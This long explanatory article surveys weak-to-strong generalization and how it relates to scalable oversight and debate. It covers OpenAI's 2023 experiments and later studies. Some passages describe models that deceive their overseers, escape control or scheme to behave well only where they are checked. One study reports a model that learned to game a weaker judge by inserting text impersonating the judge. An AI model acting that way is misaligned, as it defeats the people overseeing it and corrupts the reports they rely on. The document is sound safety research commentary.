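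With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a talk before publication, Burns described this as going from a supervisor that was right about 60% of the time to a student that was right more than 80% of the time. According to the paper, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In one passage of their announcement, Burns and colleagues slightly more cautiously placed its performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

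The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, using correct answers instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a handful of cases a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor.

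According to the talk, the method improved results on about three quarters of the language datasets. It did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small, and it helped little or did some harm on certain datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It also did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. For confidentiality, the paper's plots identify the language datasets only by shuffled numbers, so outside readers cannot tell which kinds of question the method failed on.

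EleutherAI tried the same loss with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.135). The group noted that the original experiments had also found little effect at about this scale, so its result does not contradict the large improvement for GPT-4. The evidence for that improvement comes from models that only OpenAI could train and test.

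### Small steps with intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several smaller ones. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for an even larger one. The idea is older than the paper and underlies the plan to have each aligned AI system help align its successor.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, where PGR was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small and low when it was large. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose four models of increasing size would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If the smallest supervises the largest directly and 5% of the gap is recovered, the largest scores 23%. If each model instead supervises the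 next, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's actual score and the student's score with correct labels, the second model scores 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%.

In the experiment, bootstrapping raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for larger students. With plain finetuning, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with bootstrapping through intermediate models it kept rising.

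Early trials of bootstrapping produced only small improvements on the language datasets and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues' explanation was that PGR on these tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so dividing the gap into smaller steps did not help. They concluded that this simple form of bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. When they presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, they left out this conclusion and asked instead whether bootstrapping might cause "model collapse", in which models deteriorate because they learn from other models' output.

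The chess result supports only part of the larger plan. In the experiment, each model only labelled data for its successor, while the plan expected each generation to discover better alignment methods for the next. Doing so could work better than relabelling if the research is good, or it could fail in ways that can't be seen in chess puzzles.

### Familiarity with the material

Reward modelling may have gone badly because base models do not readily represent which of two replies a person would prefer. The researchers tried to fix this with generative finetuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including good and bad replies, without telling it which the raters had preferred. They hoped this would make the relevant distinctions easier to draw out of the model's internal representations.

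The extra training also improved models that learned from correct labels, so the researchers raised the strong ceiling. PGR still increased by about 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. A strong ceiling therefore depends on the training method and is not a fixed measure of everything a model knows.

Generative finetuning combined with early stopping brought PGR on reward modelling to about 30–40%, similar to plain finetuning on the other tasks. Part of that figure depends on using correct answers to decide when to stop training, which nobody could do in practice. The highlighted reward-modelling result also used a student at the level of GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Burns and colleagues acknowledged another possible problem. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so a student trained to predict them could have picked up some of the writers' ability from the text,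 even without the ratings.

### Fewer labels and easier examples

The researchers also tried discarding the labels most likely to be wrong, keeping only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they were 70–80% accurate.

The researchers also tried several standard ways to limit how much finetuning changes a model or how closely it fits its labels. These included penalizing large weights, updating only part of the network, averaging the weights during training, and using loss functions designed for mislabelled data. None gave a significant or consistent improvement. They had not tuned each method carefully, so better versions might still work.

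People may be able to label easy cases correctly even when they cannot judge hard ones, so a separate set of experiments trained models on easy examples with correct labels. The chess puzzles had difficulty ratings from a website where people solve them. Training on easy puzzles improved a model's average accuracy, and often its accuracy on puzzles somewhat harder than those in its training set. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, the models did about as well as they had without finetuning, or slightly worse.

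For the language datasets, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it reliably. They varied only the difficulty of the training examples, keeping the number constant. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well too.

### What the team concluded

Burns and colleagues concluded in December 2023 that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" unless researchers improve it. The claim was weaker in the abstract, where they wrote "may", and in the announcement, which had "could". In the conference version they wrote "may" throughout, but still stated that simply training on human-level supervision would be insufficient and that aligning superhuman models would require "qualitatively new techniques".

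The reward-modelling results support this conclusion most directly, because reward modelling is the part of RLHF that learns from human judgement. A large model trained on a much smaller model's preferences usually failed to recover most of what it could have learned from human preferences. The experiments could not test whether a superhuman model would make equally poor use of human preferences.

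The team nevertheless found the results "highly encouraging". It presented its methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them, since none worked consistently on all three kinds of task. It could not explain why plain finetuning worked much better on the language datasets than on the preference data, and listed that question first among problems for later research.

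## Where the analogy between weak models and humans fails

In the main experiments of December 2023, small language models supervised larger ones. The results matter for the plan only if people supervising a superhuman system would get broadly similar results, which Burns and colleagues did not claim to have shown. They thought their setup removed one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the future problem, but they named two that remained, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage.

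### A supervisor that is hard to copy

Imitation saliency is the worry that a superhuman model will copy human errors more easily than today's students copy a small model's errors. In the experiments, larger students consistently copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they were also trained to match the supervisor's labels and had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. The trend could well reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are generally better at predicting human text.

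To test the extreme case, the researchers added a line to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked the student what it thought. The student could then match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating one word. Under plain finetuning, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 in the original setup. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few datasets still showed a real improvement. The confidence loss reinforces a student's own predictions, and it probably did little here because most students' predictions already matched the supervisor's.

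A superhuman model would have to predict the rater's verdict instead of reading it in the prompt, and its predictions would sometimes be wrong. A PGR near zero is therefore a worst case, not a forecast. But the original experiments may be close to the best case, since their students were poor at predicting their supervisors' labels. Nobody knows where a person supervising a superhuman model would fall between these cases.

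### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment in which they could control exactly how much of the supervisor's behaviour the student was able to copy. They took a medium-sized model's internal representation of a set of science questions, which is a long list of numbers called features, and trained simple classifiers on it. (Researchers call a classifier of this kind, trained on the internal representations of a network whose weights stay fixed, a linear probe.) They compared three sources of weak labels:

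- The supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the features, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did hardly any better.
- The researchers took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were no more accurate than the supervisor's. These errors had no pattern to learn, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
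- The researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the errors. It had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

Human raters make both random and systematic errors. A rater who occasionally presses the wrong button adds random errors, which a student model can average out if it has enough labels. But if raters trust any program with tidy comments, their errors are systematic, and hiring more raters with the same habit does not remove them.

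In a further test on three language datasets, the researchers created several sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as a small model's but had errors in different places. In one set the errors were random. In others they fell on the longest examples, on the shortest, on those where the large model's confidence was lowest, or on those it answered correctly with high confidence. PGR varied greatly between the sets. Students learned the errors on the longest examples much faster than they learned a small model's errors. They mostly failed to learn the random errors, so with those labels their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

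The labels with errors on the longest examples perhaps come closest to the case of the million lines of code, because a reviewer who can check a short program may give up on a long one. The test was harsher than such a review, since every affected example had the wrong label, while a reviewer who guessed would sometimes be right. Still, the test shows that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the student will do. Two teams of raters who are both right 80% of the time could produce very different students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) therefore proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

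Burns and colleagues pointed out that errors a student model recovers from well, such as random noise, are trivial to construct but very unlike those in the superhuman case. They wanted researchers to study the errors people actually make.

### Answers already in the training text

Today's strong models may do well because human-level answers were already in their training text, a problem called pretraining leakage. One of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained similar ones. A future model may have no examples of superhuman judgement in its training text. It might instead acquire its knowledge indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

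Leakage also affects what counts as success. On many of the language datasets, the correct label is what a competent person would say, so a student that learned to answer like one would score close to the strong ceiling. This would count as excellent weak-to-strong generalization. But a superhuman model that learned the same thing would answer only at human level, even when it had the knowledge to do better. A high PGR on these datasets therefore does not show whether the student is answering from its own knowledge or simulating a person more capable than its supervisor.

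The results across the three tasks only partly support the leakage explanation. In chess, the correct answer is the best move, which the human players in the pretraining games often missed, and students recovered less of the gap than on the language datasets. But the correct answers in the ChatGPT preference data were ordinary human judgements, which should have been at least as familiar from pretraining, and those results were the worst of the three, so something other than leakage must explain part of the difference.

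The researchers partly addressed the worry with an experiment on images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong students were built on two networks trained with DINO, a method for learning from pictures without labels, so the networks had never seen an example of the task. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted by what they show. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each DINO network using AlexNet's labels and tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

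| | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (weak supervisor) | – | 56.6% | – |
| Smaller gap: DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger gap: DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than AlexNet, so weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model never saw anyone demonstrate. But people sort photographs easily, and categories such as "dog" or "bus" may be unusually easy to recover from pictures alone. Nobody knows whether "safe to run" is a comparably natural category for a model that writes code. The students were also only linear probes on fixed networks, which may have been unable to reproduce AlexNet's particular mistakes. The experiment therefore removes leakage but does not address imitation saliency.

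Later theoretical work supports this view but doesn't settle the question. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved for a two-layer network that training on a weak model's outputs can bring out a feature the strong model learned in pretraining. They confirmed this on synthetic data, which can't contain leaked human answers. In real language models, the role of pretraining is hard to ignore. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) classifies methods that improve a model's answers without labels as semi-supervised once pretraining is included. If a model improves without labels, much of the information must have come from pretraining, and the same may be true of a strong model trained by a weak supervisor.

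### People as the weak supervisors

To check the analogy, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders, aged about eight or nine, label data for the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. The labels would contain human errors, and adults would still know the correct answers. This would test imitation saliency better than a small model can, but it would not remove leakage, because the strong model would have been trained on what adults have written about the same questions.

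*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on guessing from a blog post whether its author was a man or a woman, a task at which language models are much better than people. Five adults labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt and another 100 to measure human performance. They were right on only 53.8% of the prompt examples and 60% of the others. A model prompted with their labels did not show its full ability. A method that used no human labels reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels.

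This is some evidence that human labels can be a bad way to draw out superhuman ability, but it does not show that the model copied human mistakes. On a question with two possible answers, labels that are right 53.8% of the time contain very little information, so the prompt may simply have failed to convey the task. The human labels for the blog posts were fairly close to meaningless, which also makes one common assumption look less safe. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* acknowledges that its methods depend on the quality of the weak supervisor, but says this should matter less with people, because their labels are unlikely to be entirely meaningless.

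*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from chess, in which a model trained on records of games could sometimes play better than every player in its training data. Leakage from stronger players cannot explain this, since the data contained none. The researchers attributed the effect to low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. If players make different mistakes, the most probable move will often be better than the one any particular player would have chosen.

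Under that explanation, the effect depends on players making different mistakes, much like the random errors in the experiments with science questions. It should stop when nearly all players misjudge a position in the same way, because their shared mistake becomes the most probable move. People supervising a superhuman system would probably share many blind spots, because some things would be too hard for any of them to understand.

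### No answer key

Another difference is in how the experiments measure success. Calculating PGR requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues used these labels only for scientific purposes and acknowledged that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate. On such tasks, developers could be unable to tell whether a student's PGR was 0.8 or 0.

Suppose a student model and its human raters disagree about whether 150 out of 1,000 programs are safe. The student may have noticed dangers that the raters missed, learned a concept slightly different from safety, or misread the labels. In the laboratory, researchers can look up the correct answers. With a superhuman system, they would have to investigate the disputed programs one by one, and the hardest to judge would be those where the student's possible advantage over people was greatest.

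Without correct labels, developers would also find it harder to choose a method. Researchers know that the confidence loss helps on some tasks and not on others only because they compared each student with correct labels. A developer training a superhuman model to judge code would not know whether that task resembled the ones where the loss helps. If it did not, the loss would make the model more confident in a mistaken concept.

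On some of the language datasets, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the original large model averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. When the researchers first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers. Weak supervision had apparently made the right concept easier to find inside the network than those answers suggested, but the probe needed correct labels to find it.

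Burns and colleagues hoped that developers could instead look for signs of good generalization that need no answer key. They proposed three:

- The student disagrees with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong.
- The concept it has learned comes naturally to it, so that training does not have to change the model much.
- Its answers are consistent with one another, both logically and across different ways of asking.

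These checks could expose some failures, but a student might pass them and still have learned the wrong thing. A student that simulated a person more careful than its rater would disagree with many of the rater's mistakes. It would probably also be consistent, and simulating people comes naturally to a model trained on their writing. The first check also requires someone to know when the supervisor is wrong. CeSIA concludes that people must verify a model's generalization with a signal more reliable than unaided human judgement, and looks to scalable oversight to supply it.

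### Instructions instead of labels

An early objection to the paper was that it studies a mistake nobody would make. Suppose a superhuman system asks people to choose between two plans they cannot understand. They may know what they want in general, such as for people to flourish and not get hurt, but have no idea which plan would bring it about. They would choose at random, and any sensible developer would notice this and stop. It would be better to train the model to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks that people can judge, and then tell it in plain words to do good work and avoid harm. On this view, a model that had learned to follow instructions would most naturally keep following them when the tasks got harder. A deceptively aligned model might follow them only up to human level, but training on labels would fail in that case too.

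Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this view. On seven of the language datasets, they compared finetuning with prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. For the science questions, for instance, they asked the model to reply with 1 if the answer to a question was correct and 0 if not. In some tests they added five worked examples. Prompting worked badly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest, and with five correctly labelled examples it rivalled full finetuning on many tasks. With five examples labelled by a weak supervisor, the largest students did about as well as they did after plain finetuning on weak labels, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than either.

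A short description and a handful of examples were enough to elicit much of the largest models' knowledge. This makes the finetuning results less impressive, because weak supervision may have done little more than indicate the task. The researchers distrusted the finding for two reasons. Pretraining had probably included many of the tasks, and they conjectured that this helps prompting more than finetuning. They also thought that a prompt with examples tends to make a model predict how a useful human text would continue, whereas finetuning tends to make it output its own knowledge, however acquired. If that is right, prompting will work less well once the knowledge goes beyond anything people have written. They had not tested the conjecture, and listed it as a question for later work.

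Their reasons count more against prompting a base model than against the objection's proposal, which is to finetune the model to follow instructions. The 2022 work on GPT-3 offers some support for that proposal, since the finetuned models followed instructions about code and in other languages, which were very rare in their training data. But people could still judge those answers. When people judge a task correctly, they approve of work that does what the instruction asks, so training on their ratings rewards both following instructions and seeking approval equally. Learning to seek approval would therefore not be a bizarre mistake. A model that did so would be a human simulator, and if instructed to avoid harm, it would produce plans that looked harmless to people, whether or not they were.

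In its blog-post experiment, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested both prompting with human labels and commercial post-training, the further training that companies use to turn a base model into an assistant. Neither brought out the model's full ability to identify the bloggers' gender. This suggests that a model trained to follow instructions will not automatically use all the knowledge it has, although the result comes from one unusual task, and assistants may have learned to avoid guessing personal traits.

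The two approaches are closer in practice than the objection implies. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post explaining how the paper fits into OpenAI's plans, gives the example of training a model to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will also do so on questions they cannot. In that version, nobody has to guess at labels. The objection applies more strongly to the experiments, in which weak supervisors labelled everything, including examples on which they were barely better than chance. In both approaches, people supervise what they understand and rely on the model to generalize to what they do not, and neither the prompting results nor the finetuning results establish that it will.

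### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what we value

The objection also shows that a supervisor can be "weak" in two senses. One is lacking facts, as when a rater approves a dangerous program without knowing that it sends passwords to a stranger. The student model may have that information, and if it overrules the rater because of it, it is doing what the rater would want. But people may also disagree, or be undecided, about how much privacy to give up for how much security. Having every fact about the program does not by itself give the model the correct answer, and if it overrules the rater, it may only be replacing the rater's values with its own.

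The experiments do not separate a supervisor's failures of understanding from differences in its values. The language datasets include questions about science and ethics, each with a label that counts as correct. In the ChatGPT preference data, the correct label is the reply that a rater preferred. When a small model gets one of these wrong, it may have misunderstood the replies, or it may have understood them and given the wrong weight to politeness or brevity. A closer analogy would need a supervisor that shares people's values but understands too little to apply them, and PGR does not measure whether the small models were like that. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* notes that human labels are also subjective and vary from person to person in ways its reliability estimates may not fully handle.

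A good method should treat questions of fact and questions of value differently. Weak-to-strong research tries to prevent the student from copying its supervisor on questions of fact, but when the question is about values, copying people's preferences faithfully may be much closer to what they want. The confidence loss treats both kinds of question alike, by strengthening the student's answer whenever it conflicts with the label. This could recover knowledge the rater lacked about whether code contains a backdoor, but if applied to what a good society looks like, it would train a powerful model to be confident that people are wrong.

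Burns and colleagues assumed their plan could leave the hard questions about human values for later. Critics replied that a superhuman researcher would probably have to deal with hard philosophical problems to align its successors, and that nobody would know how to tell whether it had solved them. One answer is to give it only less controversial work, such as medical research. That would reduce the difficulty but also give up the part of the plan in which the first automated researcher works out how to align vastly more capable systems.

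## Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight

Scalable oversight helps people give better labels, whereas weak-to-strong generalization relies on the student model to generalize well from poor ones. The purpose of the 2023 experiments depends partly on how the two approaches fit together. The experiments could be early versions of a training method that developers will one day use on a superhuman model, or a laboratory version of the problem on which researchers can compare methods of any kind.

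### Leike's combinations

Leike mostly wrote about weak-to-strong generalization as a method. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), he argued that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. He expected developers to use both and thought the best mix would depend on engineering details.

Several of his combinations use scalable oversight first and weak-to-strong generalization second. People could compare a model's answers with the help of AI critiques, and weak-to-strong techniques could then turn the strongest model into a reward model based on those comparisons. Or people could judge debates in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the strong model could learn to extend those judgements to new debates. Developers could also choose between the approaches by task, using scalable oversight wherever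 people can supervise with help, and generalization where labels are scarce or where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

Leike's team aimed to bridge a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute, a target he called a rough educated guess. He also guessed how much each part might contribute. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and people's ability to judge answers better than they write them might cover another one or two, leaving one or two for scalable oversight. The figure for human judgement had some basis in OpenAI's earlier work on instruction following, where contractors' ability to judge answers was worth roughly 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than their ability to write them.

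Leike was less comfortable with using weak-to-strong training on tasks that nobody can evaluate, which he called a "leap of faith on generalization". Developers would have evidence from other tasks and could check a few cases at great expense, but they would have to trust the model on the rest. He expected a superhuman model to understand when its developers were in this position, and he saw that as a natural moment for it to turn on them.

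This is a large concession, because eliciting judgements that people cannot check was the main reason for the research. Leike suggested more modest uses for people who share his reluctance. Weak-to-strong training could reduce the number of labels that scalable oversight needs, or check a model trained another way. For instance, developers could train a model with scalable oversight and then score its behaviour with a reward model trained on unaided human labels.

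Leike saw this as one of many consistency checks. A model that passes enough of them is either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and each new check raises the ability a liar needs. The argument is weaker if the checks share a flaw, since two human simulators would agree and both be wrong. Many of the combinations also depend on a reward model trained with weak-to-strong techniques, and Leike's team had not yet studied how robust such a model is when another model is trained against it.

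### One problem, shared baselines

Soon after the paper appeared, Ansh Radhakrishnan, with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, argued that researchers should treat weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as a single research direction. He called the two approaches orthogonal, since a project can pursue both. He therefore thought that anyone proposing a method of one kind should compare it with methods of the other kind, or with a hybrid.

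Burns and colleagues had compared the confidence loss with other ways of training the student, but not with giving the supervisor help. Radhakrishnan gave a practical reason for studying the two approaches separately. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 leaves a wide gap between supervisor and student to study, but it is far too weak to follow a debate or use a critique. Models that could do so in 2023 were close to the best available, so a student could not have been much stronger than its supervisor.

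For models that are not scheming against their trainers, he proposed a common test, based on sandwiching, for both weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight methods. A small language model can stand in for the human supervisor, and only this model may train on a set of correct labels. The setup from Burns and colleagues then serves as a test bed, and the confidence loss is one of many methods it could compare.

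Radhakrishnan also sketched two hybrids. In the first, a human rater asks the model to criticize both of its answers, then chooses between them and records how confident the choice is. Developers then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or add a loss that encourages confident predictions. In the second, a person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. Developers add noise to the team's labels, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of the team. The earlier experiment with classifiers of science questions gives some reason to doubt the second hybrid, because the student model filtered out the added noise but kept its supervisor's systematic errors.

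### Hard subjects that people can check

Radhakrishnan thought it was misleading to rank tasks by difficulty with those people can do at the bottom, those they can only judge in the middle and those they cannot judge at the top. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it, perhaps simply because they have put more work into it. People may therefore be able to supervise an AI system well on some subjects that are as hard as the ones they cannot yet judge.

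He suggested training AI systems on such subjects, with reliable human labels, in the hope that the good behaviour carries over to alignment research. This would require the system to generalize across domains, from one hard subject to another, whereas the weak-to-strong plan requires it to generalize across difficulty, from questions that people can judge to harder ones that they can't. Radhakrishnan expected generalizing across domains to be easier, and thought it would probably be enough for most of the work needed to establish that the first transformative AI systems are safe. Generalizing across difficulty would become unavoidable later, by which time AI might have helped with much of the research.

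The approach would also make testing easier. Developers could run sandwiching tests in the checkable subjects, where correct answers exist, on the same AI system they plan to use for alignment research, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from smaller models. But a scheming system could probably tell the subjects apart and behave well only in the ones people can check.

Radhakrishnan admitted that he did not know cryptography well and that the transfer was far from guaranteed. He had in mind transfer from cryptography to another part of computer science, and agreed that transfer to population ethics would look much harder. It is unclear whether alignment research is more like computer science or population ethics in this respect. Researchers disagree about what good alignment research is, as Filan had pointed out to Leike, so a model could learn excellent technical habits from cryptography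 and still lack a standard for judging its alignment work.

The 2023 experiments provide little evidence either way, because in the main tests each student was trained and scored on the same kind of question. They do suggest that generalizing from easy problems to hard ones can fail, since training on easy chess puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

### What is a weak-to-strong technique?

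In January 2025, a reader of both posts asked what a weak-to-strong technique was supposed to be. Several common definitions of scalable oversight include any way of getting good behaviour from an AI system when people's ability to grade it is limited. On that view, supervising a large model with a small one simulates the problem, so it makes no sense to list it as an alternative to the methods for solving it. The reader also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model is not deceptive and could supply its own.

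Another reader replied that weak-to-strong generalization is a phenomenon and a research area within scalable oversight, concerned with how a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to demonstrate. On this view, it becomes an alignment technique only when someone specifies how people will give the demonstrations and how the student will use them. People should still ultimately be the teachers, even if a trusted weaker AI supplies some extra data.

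A strong model's own labels may well be more accurate than its supervisor's, but people must first use their judgement to specify which question the model should answer. The experiments study what happens when that judgement is poor.

The terminology has not settled. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) counts weak-to-strong generalization among the methods of scalable oversight, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts the two. The experimental setup can be judged separately from the training methods tried in it. A method such as the confidence loss eventually has to work on a superhuman model with no answer key. The setup could be valuable even if every method tried so far fails, provided that it ranks methods in roughly the same order as they would rank if people were supervising a superhuman system. Even as a test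 bed, it therefore depends on the fourth premise of the plan, that results from pairs of models carry over.

### Better supervisors, slightly better students

About two months after the original paper, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to combine the approaches in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, using GPT-2 models and science exam questions. They tried AI assistance, debate, and combining several supervisors. In one test, they replaced a single small supervisor with 17, each trained on a different random sample of the data, which raised supervision accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The smallest student improved by about two percentage points, but the more accurate supervision did not help the largest, which stayed at 68.2%, now slightly below the supervisors' combined accuracy.

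*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used more capable models from the openly available Qwen family, with versions of Qwen-7B as supervisors and Qwen-14B as the student. For each question, two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers attached the transcript to the question and finetuned Qwen-7B on these examples with correct labels. They trained four supervisors this way, each on different debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions to label new data for the student.

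| Dataset | Weak supervisor, no debate | Student, plain finetuning | Student, debate and four supervisors | Strong ceiling | PGR without and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 77% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
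| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

The gains in PGR look impressive because the gaps between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling are so small. On the first three datasets, the student's accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less. On the preference data, even the strong ceiling was barely better than chance, so a PGR of 70% there means almost nothing. The method did beat the confidence loss on all four datasets, the kind of comparison Radhakrishnan had asked for. But the student was only twice the size of its supervisors, and the confidence loss had helped most when the difference in size was much greater.

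Debate alone accounted for only part of the improvement. With a single supervisor that had read the debates, PGR rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on the first three datasets and not at all on the fourth. Most of the gain came from averaging four supervisors that had read different debates, while averaging four that had read the same debates helped much less. Different debates probably led the supervisors to make different mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that students recover well from errors without a pattern.

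### When the supervisor falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping control. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, for each role. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

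p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers also fitted lines relating these ratings to a model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated the chance of success for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

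With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, which makes the debate figure less encouraging.

These estimates extend results from single games to whole chains, and the overseen models misbehaved only because they were prompted to. Because the models did not train on the overseer's verdicts, the estimates cover supervision alone. A student that generalizes well from imperfect verdicts might do better.

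More recent work has tested whether a critic improves the verdicts themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's solution was correct. In the basic version, only the model that wrote the solution argued for it, while in the other a second copy of that model could agree or object. In their expanded account, *When does debate help a weak judge* (June 2026), the critic helped in five of eight pairings of model and subject. Accuracy in those five rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

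The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. This pattern rests on only eight pairings, so it is plausible but not established. One commenter objected that a critic that is free to agree is a grading aid, and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the two sides compete. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and planned to test a competitive one in training.

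### Training under a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition in training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge, and its verdicts determined the reward. The judge did not change during training. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used correct answers to measure the results, but not to train either version.

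Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of cases, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% peak without debate, and stayed there. A model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues report this as a PGR of 45%, but they measure the gap from the model trained without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the weak supervisor. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, so on the original definition PGR was about 56% at the peak without debate and 76% with it. The student therefore did much better than its judge even without a critic. Debate was more useful for making the improvement last, which matters because developers without correct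 answers cannot tell when to stop training.

This benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation by default. They discuss a similar experiment from the same year, in which Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

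*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the weak model writes critiques instead of labels or verdicts, and the strong model learns from the better ones how to revise its answers. This requires less of the supervisor, because a critique only has to suggest a useful direction. The strong model improved during training at following instructions and answering difficult science questions, but the results depended heavily on the quality of the critiques.

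In all these experiments, language models took the place of human supervisors. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and student had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such difference. If it holds generally, experiments with small models will make debate look worse than it is compared with methods that only change how the student learns. Researchers relying on those experiments could then abandon debate even if it would have worked better with people.

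## Why a student can outperform its teacher

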